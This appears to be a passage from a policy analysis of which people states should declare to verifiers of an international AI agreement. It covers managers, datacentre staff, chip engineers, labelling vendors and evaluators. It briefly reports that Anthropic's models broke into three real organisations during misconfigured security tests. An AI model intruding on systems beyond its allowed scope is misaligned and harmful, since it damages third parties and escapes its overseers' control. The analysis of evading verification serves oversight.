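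Press reports would not fill the gap, because in August OpenAI confirmed that it had a new technology chief for computing but refused to say who it was (Ruddarraju). Katti planned to stay on as an adviser, and so did Fidji Simo, who gave up the company's number two job in July, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job*. A rule that covered only people who manage staff would leave out both advisers, however much influence they kept.

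### Domestic rules that make companies name their managers

Britain's Senior Managers Regime deals with turnover by attaching duties to posts. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. Regulators define a set of senior functions, such as chief executive, finance chief, risk chief and chair of the board. The firm proposes a person for each function it must fill, and the regulator must approve that person before they start. The application includes a statement of the candidate's responsibilities. Banks and the largest other firms also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, which makes it easier to spot areas nobody covers.

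If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that part of the business, but it must prove that the manager failed to take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have taken. The firm itself certifies the fitness of a larger group below the senior managers every year, without the regulator's approval. One function covers people in a parent company who have significant influence over the firm. The chair and the heads of the main board committees need prior approval, but ordinary non-executive directors do not.

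Much of this would transfer to AI. A developer could make one person responsible for allocating chips to training and another for the infrastructure, and tell the verifier when either was replaced. Under the British rules as they stood in 2025, a stand-in could cover a temporary or unforeseen absence for up to 12 weeks without approval. That is too long for AI, since a developer can finish a training run in 12 weeks. But a declaration doesn't need prior approval, so a developer could report a new name within days.

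The American industrial security rule, 32 CFR Part 117, is concerned with influence over companies that handle classified information. A company that needs access to such information must identify its *key management personnel*. These always include the senior official with ultimate authority over the site, the security officer and the official who runs the insider threat programme. They also include officials who hold a majority interest in the company, or who have direct or indirect authority to influence its management or its classified work. The first three officials must hold security clearances at the same level as the company's own. The company also declares foreign ownership, including holdings as small as 5 per cent of its shares, and must report changes among its key managers.

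Some senior people don't need classified information or can't get a clearance, so the rule lets the government agree to exclude them. The board usually passes a resolution naming each excluded officer and affirming that the person doesn't need classified information, will not have it and can't use the position to harm the classified work. The company gives a copy to the government's security agency. An excluded officer remains an officer and can keep running other parts of the business.

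Formally excluding executives from a sensitive project would be dangerous if a developer could use it to keep them away from the verifier. A chief financial officer excluded by the board might still fund the project. Personnel declarations should therefore also list excluded officers and the scope of each exclusion. Allocation records showing that an excluded executive approved chips for the project would then be evidence that the company had filed a false statement.

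### Signed statements

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, makes executives vouch for information that other people produce. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report, stating that they have read the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood. They must also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and confirm that they have recently evaluated them and told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. Section 906 requires a separate certificate. An executive who knowingly signs a false one faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and one who does so wilfully faces up to 20 years and $5 million.

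Scher models the five-signature statements in his catalogue on these sections. He considers the statements cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

If the developer chooses the signatories, it could pick five people who know nothing about the violation, and all five could honestly sign. The measure becomes more demanding if the verifier chooses them from the declaration. Suppose a developer declares 40 managers, four of whom know about a banned project. If the verifier picks five at random, the chance that at least one of them knows is about 43 per cent, and with ten it is about 70 per cent. Anyone selected who knows must then sign a lie, refuse or report the project. This does not guarantee exposure, since a well-chosen conspirator will sign, and the project's managers could also be missing from the declaration.

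The wording of the statement matters as much as who signs it. Someone in marketing could sign "No restricted research is under way" in good faith even if it were false. A manager who must certify which projects received more than 1,000 chips last quarter is making a claim about her own work, which a technician's account or an electricity bill could show to be false.

Sarbanes-Oxley also relies on prosecutors who are independent of the company. A government has good reason to prosecute a false signature if the developer broke an international agreement against that government's wishes, but it won't prosecute if it ordered the violation itself.

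### What managers could tell a verifier

Executives often can't explain why a training method works, and a verifier can learn little about algorithms from them. It can instead ask them who requested 20,000 chips in May and which project they came from. But some executives know far more than their titles suggest. Chen said that he and Pachocki try to understand each of the 300 projects as deeply as they can, and according to Palazzolo's chart, Brockman spends most of his time writing code.

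A more serious problem is that executives can deliberately stay uninformed. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tries to prevent this by making them responsible for the controls that should keep them informed, but a jury may still believe a chief executive who claims ignorance. Prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth under the Act. Former finance chiefs testified against him, but he maintained that his subordinates had hidden the fraud, and the jury acquitted him in 2005. Requiring a written purpose for every large allocation of chips would help more than a general certificate, since a manager would have to produce the record or explain its absence.

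Executives also have the most to lose by talking. They own shares, and under a research ban the one who approved a banned run may be the chief offender, so few would confess. Managers made up a large share of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, which suggests that some senior people do report wrongdoing, and those who have left may speak more freely. The researchers who spoke to Bloomberg under their own names about Google's chip allocation had left the company, and several were running their own companies. They had no crime to hide, so this is only weak evidence that former managers would report a banned run, but it is a reason to keep them on the list for a couple of years.

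Even if a manager lies, the verifier gets a dated account to compare with other people's. Leaders can also make silence harder to excuse. Scher cites James Schlesinger, who as CIA director in 1973 ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. If a head of government gave a similar order and stated that a superior's instruction is no defence, managers could at least no longer believe that they were only doing their duty.

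Figureheads are a harder problem, because a title can differ from real power even when nobody intends to deceive. *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026) relays The Verge's account that Altman remains chief executive while Brockman runs daily operations. A month earlier, Palazzolo's chart had described Brockman as a key player not immediately at the top. Someone trying to mislead a verifier could hide the real decision-maker much more effectively, by declaring a respectable manager who signs whatever that person sends.

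Under the American test of direct or indirect authority, that declaration is false, whatever the job title. The British approach would make the figurehead answerable for decisions he didn't make, so he has a reason to object, and a sensible person would ask to see those decisions first. That protection fails in a state project, because the government that appointed the figurehead also decides whether to punish him. The people who request chips are then better witnesses than the declared manager, because they know whose decision they have to wait for.

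## Cloud, datacentre and chip engineering staff

A manager who gives a project 20,000 chips depends on other people to keep them running, many of whom work for another company. Few of these people could judge how good the resulting model is, but they know how many machines a building holds, how heavily the machines are used and who pays for them. Nobody can carry out a large training run without some of them. A declaration can include most of them as a headcount. It needs to name only the few who have privileged access to a training cluster or decide who may use it, and the engineers who know how to build one.

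### Builders and permanent staff

An AI datacentre employs far more people during construction than after it opens. Microsoft said in September 2025 that more than 3,000 people had worked on its site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, at the peak of construction. It expected to employ about 500 people there permanently, and about 800 once it had finished a second datacentre. For its site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, Meta forecast about 5,000 construction workers at the peak and 500 permanent jobs. Companies publish such figures partly to win local support, so the figures are probably too high. They also don't show how many of the permanent staff would work for agencies.

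Declaring a single total per site would confuse the verifier. Between two annual declarations, a site could go from 3,000 people to 500 for innocent reasons, and hardly any of the 500 would have been among the 3,000. Separate, dated counts of builders and permanent staff solve this.

Builders are useful witnesses, but they soon move to other sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, checks a plant's design during construction to make sure that it has no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at AI datacentres, where a hidden room could hold an undeclared cluster. An electrician who wired a hall that isn't on the plans could confirm that it exists, but by the time a verifier looks for her she may be working on another datacentre far away. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest that governments searching for chips interview technicians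 who specialise in building datacentres. The declaration would only need to list the main contractor and the electrical firms, not each worker, since the firms' payrolls record who worked where. The verifier could also ask these firms which sites the crews went to next.

Once a site is open, its minimum staff depends on how many posts it must fill around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so each post takes at least four full-time people, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. A site that always has one technician, one power engineer and one guard on duty therefore needs about 15 people.

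Very small sites need fewer staff, and *How to Catch a GPU* notes that smaller facilities leave fewer traces partly for this reason. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100s, which fit into two servers that one person could look after. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a state breaking a ban on large training runs might spread the work over many sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips at each. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips and employ about 300 people, at 15 a site. But the staff at each could believe that they worked at an ordinary small datacentre, and only the people who linked the sites would know about the whole project.

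### What each job lets a person see

Datacentre technicians install and replace servers, so they know how many chips a hall contains. Under the draft agreement, each state would give the technical body a register of its chip clusters, with types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it every 90 days. A technician can compare the register with the racks she works on. She also knows what happens to faulty chips, and the technician who unplugged a chip is the person most likely to know whether it was really broken. If a site with 100,000 chips reported 2 per cent of them broken in a year (an assumed figure), those 2,000 chips would be enough for 125 clusters at the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues would have states treat broken chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction.

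Power engineers see how much electricity each hall uses. They may notice when a training run starts, because thousands of chips then compute and pause in step, making the load rise and fall. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, which could power chips without the official meters recording it. The site's own engineers would know about both.

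Network engineers know how the chips connect, which matters if an agreement restricts those connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one promising restriction, in which a group of, for example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. That link could carry text to users, but it would be far too slow for the data that chips exchange when they train a model together. A network engineer would have to change the cabling or the settings to get around the limit.

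Guards know who and what enters and leaves a site. Under the draft, a state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal call, and officials may inspect people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. A guard could say whether any lorries left the night before the call.

The cloud company staff who matter for declarations may never visit the datacentre. Cluster reliability engineers keep the machines working and fix failed jobs. They have records of when each job started, how many chips it used and which account it ran under. Capacity planners decide which customer gets which cluster and for how long. Account managers know who signed the contract and who came to the meetings.

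Cloud and datacentre staff don't normally see what a customer is computing, because cloud companies offer their customers privacy. How much they see depends on the service. If a customer rents whole servers and installs its own software, the provider may see little more than that the machines are on. If the customer uses the provider's software for scheduling jobs, it leaves a record of each job, but it can name the jobs whatever it likes. Baker and colleagues think power measurements might distinguish training from everyday use of a finished model, but consider them too coarse to verify detailed rules. Staff can therefore contradict a claim that a hall was idle in March, but usually not a claim that it was used to train a weather model.

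| Job | Usually sees | Usually doesn't see | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction crews | Layout, wiring and cooling | Which chips arrive later | Company entry for the builder, with dates and peak numbers |
| Datacentre technicians | Chip numbers, serial numbers, faults | Whose job is running | Counted |
| Power engineers | Electricity use by hall, generators | What the electricity is for | Counted |
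| Network engineers | Links inside and outside the site | The content of the traffic | Counted, or named with administrator access |
| Security guards | People and goods at the gate | What the machines do | Counted |
| Cluster reliability engineers | Job records and customer accounts | The customer's model and data | Named with administrator access, otherwise counted |
| Capacity planners | Who gets which chips and when | What the customer does with them | Named above an agreed number of chips |
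| Account managers | The customer's identity and contract | Technical details | Named if they serve a frontier developer, otherwise under the company entry |

Baker and colleagues describe a simple way for employees to check such claims in confidence without giving the verifier the company's secrets. The company loads its claims, such as how it divided its chips among projects, onto a single computer. An employee reads the claims that concern her own work, while a representative of the company and one of the verifier supervise without seeing the screen. The verifier takes away only a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which proves that the company made the same claims elsewhere. A technician might need to read only one line, about the number of chips in her hall.

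### Names for the people with the keys

Anyone with administrator access to a cluster big enough for restricted training should have a named entry. An administrator can start a job that no customer asked for, give it a harmless name and delete the records afterwards, so the other job records can be trusted only if the administrators can. (The same is true of a developer's own system administrators.) The number of administrators is fairly small. Google's guidance for reliability engineers recommends at least eight people for an on-call team based at one site, and a cluster that trains frontier models might need several such teams. If ten clusters had 50 administrators each, there would be 500 names, about as many as the managers.

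The cloud company's access system already records who holds these access rights. Some engineers receive them for a few hours to repair a fault. The declaration could give the number of these engineers and name only people who hold the rights for longer than an agreed period. Where AI agents do this work, the declaration should name the person who sets their permissions.

Declarations should name capacity planners for the same reason they name managers at a developer. A run on rented chips can't go ahead unless somebody reserves the chips. At a cloud company with many thousands of customers, the rule should cover only planners who can reserve enough chips for a restricted run. Although account managers seldom decide anything, the table gives a named entry to the account manager for a frontier developer, because that person would know if a new customer with an unfamiliar name had the same people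 behind it.

Designers of AI agreements have paid little attention to these jobs. *How to Catch a GPU* compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals. Six would track chip production, but only two would require cloud companies to check who their customers are, and only two would monitor where researchers work.

A leaked list of administrators would do more harm than a leaked list of researchers, because someone who can stop a training run can also steal the model. The verifier could accept a staff number for anyone listed because of what they control, and learn the name only at the interview. That wouldn't work for people the verifier has to track when they change employers.

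### Hosts in third countries

Computer security normally assumes that some parties can be trusted. A customer who suspects the cloud company may still rely on the chip's designer, for example. Baker and colleagues stress that a government could organise designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to deceive a verifier together. Staff at a datacentre abroad, like those of any foreign supplier, are harder to draw into such a scheme, but they are easy to leave out of declarations, since the developer's state and the host state may each assume that the other is responsible for them.

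The people who run a datacentre may work for different companies and in different countries. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a datacentre in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 was to build and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle were to operate. The technicians would live in the Emirates, some administrators might work from Texas, and whoever decides which model trains there would probably be in San Francisco.

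The simplest rule is for each state to declare the people who work on its territory, whoever employs them. This matches the draft by Scher and colleagues, in which each state registers the chip clusters within its own jurisdiction. The Emirates would count the technicians, and the United States would name the administrators and planners. The developer's state should also declare the foreign host as a company entry, so that each site appears in two declarations. If the Emirates counted 200 technicians at a site that the United States had not mentioned, the verifier would have reason to ask Washington about the omission.

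A host in a country outside the agreement has no obligations to the verifier. Under the draft, customers from non-member countries would have their use of chips inside member states monitored like anyone else's, and Scher and colleagues mention that members could go further and stop renting chips to them. A developer from a member state who rents chips in a non-member country is harder to deal with. The draft would presume against exporting AI chips to that country, but this would not affect chips already there. The developer's state could require the rental contract to oblige the host to make its staff available for interviews. A law-abiding state would enforce this condition, but if the state wanted a secret run and ignored it, the best hope would be that one of the host's staff comes forward.

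Privacy law can limit declarations even in friendly countries. A European host might be free to report that it employs 40 technicians, but need a specific legal basis to give a foreign body its administrators' names. An agreement would have to create that basis, or the most important entries would be missing from the countries where witnesses have the most protection.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

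Systems engineers make thousands of chips work as a single machine. Like the administrators, they see a great deal, but they also have the know-how to do this work. The prosecution of Linwei Ding is the best-documented case of a systems engineer trying to sell that know-how.

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential information about the supercomputers that train its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* sets out the trial evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than two thousand pages to a personal account. The pages described Google's TPU chips, its systems built on graphics chips, the software that lets chips communicate, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. In the same period,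 while still employed by Google, he discussed becoming technology chief of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts in August (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). He ruled that the evidence could not prove Ding had known or intended, when he copied the files, that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business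 network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The case is good evidence that people outside the research teams hold valuable know-how. A declaration limited to people who design or train models would have left Ding out. In a passage addressed to investors, his company, Zhisuan, cited experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and proposed to replicate and upgrade it, without mentioning a new kind of model.

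It's less clear that a list would have caught Ding. He didn't resign until December 2023, so for most of the period a complete American declaration would have shown him as a Google engineer. Attendance records would have supported this, since prosecutors said an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was in the office while he was in China promoting his company. The clue would have been his appearance in two declarations, as an engineer in California and as the chief executive of a company in China. China would have had to declare the executives of a small start-up, and both lists would have needed identifying details besides names, since he also went by Leon Ding.

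The case doesn't show whether the know-how was enough. Ding promised investors he would build a supercomputer, but neither the verdict nor the press reports mention a working machine. He also took documents, and a list of people can't stop anyone from copying files. After the August ruling, it isn't a proven case of a state recruiting an engineer either.

### The former ASML engineers

A Chinese project to build chipmaking machines comes closer to that. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secure laboratory in Shenzhen where former engineers of the Dutch company ASML built a prototype of its most advanced machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) to print the finest patterns on chips. Only ASML sells these machines. The article relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and the Chinese authorities did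 not respond to questions.

According to these sources, copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the veterans' intimate knowledge of it. Recruiters looked for recently retired, Chinese-born engineers, who knew a lot and faced fewer professional constraints. China's wider campaign to recruit chip experts from abroad offered signing bonuses that started at three to five million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the facility, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases.

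This story shows several weaknesses in personnel declarations. A list of current staff omits retirees, and the recruiters approached engineers after they had retired. European privacy laws limit ASML's ability to track former employees, and legal action has not made up for this. In 2019 ASML won $845 million from a former engineer accused of stealing secrets, who filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, still operates in Beijing with government support. Searching Chinese payrolls for the names of former ASML staff would also fail if they worked under new names. A verifier with a list of retired engineers could instead ask to speak to each of them once a year and investigate any who could not be produced. This would not have found everyone, because a retired engineer could take the call in Shenzhen and claim to be in Eindhoven. Some recruits were not hidden, however. Lin Nan,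 who had led ASML's work on light sources, runs a team at a Shanghai institute that filed eight patents in 18 months, so anyone could have found him by reading the patents.

The project also bears on how many people can keep a secret. Thousands of engineers work in the wider effort, which Huawei helps to coordinate, but Huawei keeps its teams apart and few employees know the full scope. Some insiders still talked to a news agency, whose story appeared most of a year after the team had finished the prototype. If a secret training run took three months, then with a similar delay the model would be in use before anyone reported the run.

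Reuters found no sign that the machine works as intended. It generates the right light but had produced no working chips by December 2025. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. A Reuters report in 2026 still described the machine as years from production. The project also used parts from older ASML machines and had help with the optics from research institutes, so it's difficult to say how much the veterans achieved on their own. The project didn't break any agreement on AI. Export controls stopped ASML from selling the machines to China but didn't stop retired engineers from moving there.

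### When to list chip designers and fabrication staff

Engineers at firms like ASML need named entries in an AI declaration only if the agreement restricts chip research. If it limits only training runs, designing a faster chip is legal, and a designer who changes jobs brings nobody much closer to a secret run because the know-how takes too long to become useful. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercially available chips made with EUV came in 2019. The verifier mainly needs to know where finished chips go, and it can follow them from the factory. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Company entries for a dozen or so firms would cover most of the supply chain without naming any of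 the roughly one million people who work for hardware companies.

Article VIII of the draft changes the position by restricting advances in AI chip manufacturing and the design of more powerful or efficient chips. The reasons concern verification as well as speed. More efficient chips do the same work with less electricity, so a datacentre full of them is easier to hide. Tracking chips is also feasible only because so few factories can make them, and a new manufacturing method could let someone produce untracked chips.

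Under that rule, a chip architect's normal job could become illegal when the agreement takes effect. Like an AI researcher whose field had closed, she would have knowledge that a secret project would pay for. It would then make sense to name the leading designers and process engineers, and to keep them on the list after they retire. Most factory staff would still not need to be named, because the draft allows factories to go on making existing types of chip under monitoring. An operator on an established line does nothing restricted, unlike the engineers developing the next process. A harder problem is that the same companies, and sometimes the same people, also design chips for phones, and the draft leaves the exact definitions of AI chips and related hardware to an annex that nobody has written.

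Knowledge like Ding's is different because it applies to chips that already exist. A violator with 10,000 smuggled chips needs someone who can make them work together, whatever the agreement permits in chip design. Declarations under any limit on training should therefore name systems engineers with experience of very large clusters, and keep listing them for some years after they leave.

Staff at chip companies may also be useful witnesses even without a ban on research. Some verification schemes would build security features into the chips themselves, and a state could try to defeat them by secretly altering a design before the factory prints it. Baker and colleagues interviewed someone with experience in hardware manufacturing, who said that many people in the company would by default know about a change to an existing chip's *mask* (the template the factory prints from). Software enforces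 an approval process that leaves a paper trail, several layers of staff sign off the change, and others test the finished chips for anomalies.

That's one person's account, and it describes only what happens "by default". A government that controlled the factory could order an exception, or could plant the weakness in a new design from the beginning, which the remark doesn't cover. But an exception would involve people who normally enforce the process and would know that something odd had happened. A company entry is enough to reach them, because the verifier would choose whom to meet after seeing who signed.

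Even that entry is politically difficult for TSMC, which is based in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, and neither Beijing nor Washington recognises it as a separate state. Beijing would object to a declaration made by Taipei, and Taiwan would not accept one made by Beijing. The United States could avoid the dispute by declaring TSMC as a supplier of Nvidia, with commercial contracts requiring it to provide staff for interview.

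Hardware security researchers deserve attention whether or not the agreement restricts chip research, because anyone who wanted to defeat security features in chips, or tamper with the devices that monitor them, would probably need specialists in attacking hardware. An academic in the field told Baker and colleagues that perhaps a handful of American groups do this very well, and that they know one another. The same academic put the total number of hardware security researchers in the United States at 100 to 200, including graduate students. Another estimated at least 200 in Europe. Baker and colleagues think a verifier could identify most of the leading researchers and give them a chance to report anything suspicious. A few hundred names would be easy to add, and the verifier would want to know these people anyway, because it would need some of them to test its own equipment. Many work at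 universities, however, so a rule that covered only AI developers and their suppliers would miss them.

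## Data-labelling firms, outside testers and other contractors

The firms that sell training data to AI developers sign up hundreds of thousands of people, nearly all of whom know little about the models they help to improve. A few of the firms' managers know a lot, as do the outside testers who try out models before release. A declaration can list most of these suppliers by company. It should also name the few people who hold a developer's specifications or have privileged access to its unreleased models or training systems, however many contracts separate them from the developer.

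### What the suppliers do

*Data labelling* once meant tagging pictures and text so that a machine could learn from them, but much of the work is now teaching chatbots how to answer. Josh Dzieza's 2026 feature for The Verge and New York Magazine draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Some write rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer contains, and others grade a model's answers against them. Some write the ideal answer, then explain each step in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Developers sometimes want only questions that their model gets wrong, and finding those can take hours. In the most elaborate projects, teams of lawyers or consultants pretend to work for an invented company and write a hundred or more emails, slide decks and forecasts, which another team then uses to test a model.

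Vendors also build *reinforcement-learning environments*. An environment is simulated software, such as a copy of an accounting program, in which a model attempts a task and a program scores the result. Models became good at programming partly because a computer can check whether code works, and environments are meant to provide similar checks for other jobs. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023 that recruits professionals to produce training data, bought the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026). An environment probably needs far fewer people than a labelling project, but its designers have to know which skill the developer wants to train and how to score it.

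Outside testers check models that the public can't use yet for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. A developer may give them a version without its usual safeguards. Staffing agencies supply engineers who work with the developer's code but are on somebody else's payroll. AI developers rarely say how many of these engineers they use. In March 2019 Google had 102,000 employees and about 121,000 temporary and contract staff, according to The New York Times. Many of the 121,000 had nothing to do with AI, but a list of Google's employees would have left out more than half of the people who worked for it.

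### How many people this is

Mercor has 400 staff in San Francisco and more than 100,000 freelancers, according to CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, broadcast in October 2026. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform in a given week. Its competitor Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates. Surge AI, another competitor, has hundreds of thousands of gig workers, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, which cites the magazine Fast Company.

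These figures add up to around a million people, about as many as Scher and colleagues count in the hardware industry. They are less reliable than the hardware figures because the firms quote them to attract customers, they include people who have signed up but may do no work for months, and one person can sign up with several firms. If Mercor's share of 30,000 out of 100,000 is typical, fewer than a third of these people work in any given week.

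Nobody could keep a list of names up to date for such a workforce. Dzieza describes one project on which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta, as many as Scher and colleagues estimate for the technical staff of all the top AI companies combined. Mercor told the workers to expect work until the end of the year, ended the project in early November, and then invited them to do the same job under another name for $16 an hour instead of $21. A contractor interviewed for bianet's *Humans in the machine* saw the workforce on her project triple soon after she joined. An annual list of names would be out of date on the day the state submitted it, and a headcount would be little better.

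Mercor's 400 staff are much easier to declare, and probably include most of the people who run its projects.

### Labellers and project leads

Most labellers would make poor witnesses because the firms deliberately keep them uninformed. Managers refer to the developer only as "the client" and to each project by a codename. Workers who discover who the client is are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. One man told Dzieza that he listened to slowed-down audio clips and marked, to the millisecond, when each speaker started and stopped. He assumed he was helping a chatbot hold a natural conversation, but he didn't know. He could tell a verifier what he did and when, but not which developer wanted it or whether the order was unusually large.

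Data-labelling firms have several layers of managers, from team leads to the people responsible for a whole project. Someone near the top must agree with the developer how much data it wants, on which subjects, by what date and to what standard. Customers often also share proprietary data and prototype products with the vendor, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). A project lead who has handled orders from three developers may know more about how they differ than almost any of the developers' own employees, which is one reason to name her in a declaration.

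She could also notice a violation early, because a developer usually orders data before training on it. Suppose an agreement caps the size of new models, and a developer that has declared no new model orders 50,000 expert tasks in chemistry. The verifier would have a reason to ask what the tasks were for, and the lead would know which abilities they were meant to test. The order alone wouldn't prove a violation, since developers also buy data to improve existing models.

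To make use of the fragments of information that labellers have, vendors could be required to keep a register that matches each project's codename to its client, lead, dates and number of workers. If a labeller mentioned a project called Raven, the verifier could then look up the client. A violator could defeat the register by ordering through a front company, because the vendor would unknowingly record the wrong client. It could also avoid vendors by generating the data with AI or using its own employees. So leads are useful witnesses mainly when a developer buys data openly and might later break a rule.

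One vendor may soon work for developers in rival states. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is looking for clients there, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, which cites two people who know of the plan. If it signs Chinese developers, the United States and China would both have reason to declare the company. Each would also want to know what the other could learn by interviewing the same project leads, so the agreement would need to limit inspectors' questions to work ordered by the inspected state's developers.

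### Scale AI and Mercor

Customers of these firms act as if vendors have valuable information. In June 2025 Meta took a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI. Sources told Reuters that Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to pay it about $200 million that year but now intended to leave. Microsoft was also pulling back, and xAI was looking to leave. Five sources said that Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities and plans to a rival.

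OpenAI is a weaker example. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reported that OpenAI was cutting ties with Scale AI days after Meta's investment, but Reuters' sources said it had decided to pull back several months earlier. Google had also been looking for other suppliers for more than a year. The Meta deal seems to have sped up departures that were partly under way. A rival's purchase of nearly half a company is also a more obvious threat than one manager changing jobs.

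Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive, moved to Meta with a few of his employees to take a leading role in its AI work. If declarations covered only developers' direct employees, his first entry would have been at Meta, although his company had been working for Meta's main competitors. A named entry for him at Scale would have shown where he came from.

In March 2026 criminals planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Reports that this included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed at the time. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work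 after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) cites a Wired report that the breach may have exposed criteria for choosing data, labelling protocols and training strategies.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Their different responses make it hard to say how much the stolen material was worth. But a vendor's staff, or anyone who steals from them, can learn about several developers at once.

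The breach is also a reason not to name labellers in declarations. The stolen files may contain the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 current and former contractors and customers, and the hackers claimed to have video interview recordings and identity documents. A government register of the same people would be a bigger target than one company's database, and the verifier would gain very little.

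### Testers and unreleased models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely because of its skill at finding security flaws. A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorised access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

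They also had to work out where the model was. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they guessed, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor. If this is right, an employee of one vendor supplied the login, and a breach at another vendor helped the group find the model.

Bloomberg's account relied on a single unnamed person, supported by documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor. The group was reportedly still using the model two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks.

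A list of Anthropic's employees would have omitted the person with the login, who worked for a contractor. Listing the contractor's staff by name wouldn't have prevented the misuse, but it would have helped an investigator find out afterwards who else there had similar access and which of them had left.

Declarations need to name only some of the people with access to a model. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access to Mythos. Most of them could only type requests and read the replies, which doesn't teach anyone to build a model. Testers who have a version with its safeguards removed, or access to the *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), are far fewer and should have named entries. Their companies' entries can cover everyone else.

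In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, which it had run with Irregular, an outside security firm. To understand such an accident, a verifier would have to question the people who set up the test network and those who watched the models' activity. In a joint test these people may work for two companies, in which case the developer's staff list would include only some of them. The verifier would have the same problem when checking a developer's claim that an undeclared run was only a test.

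### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Most testers receive a model for a limited period and send back a report. An embedded evaluator would see failed experiments, hear managers' discussions and know which runs were about to start.

An outside evaluator with employee-level access could easily be left off every list. Evaluators aren't the developer's staff, and if a charity or public body pays them, they aren't vendors in the usual sense either, because they sell the developer nothing. The coverage rule should therefore be based on access. For example, it could require a named entry for anyone who has employee-level access for more than 30 days, giving their employer, who pays them, the dates of access and the developers they have worked in before.

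The work history matters because evaluators may move between developers. Someone who spent six months at each of four developers could compare their methods in a way that hardly any employee can, and that ability would be useful to a secret project. It would make sense to keep evaluators on the list for a year or two after their work ends.

Outside evaluators are difficult to use as witnesses because developers let them into meetings on the understanding that they will keep secrets. If a developer expected a foreign verifier to question its evaluators about everything they saw, it would probably show them less, which would harm the domestic scheme. One compromise is to let the verifier ask a narrow question that evaluators can answer without describing any method, such as whether the runs the developer declared in the last quarter match the runs they saw. This also gives evaluators some protection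 from pressure, since everyone knows the question in advance.

### Two nuclear precedents

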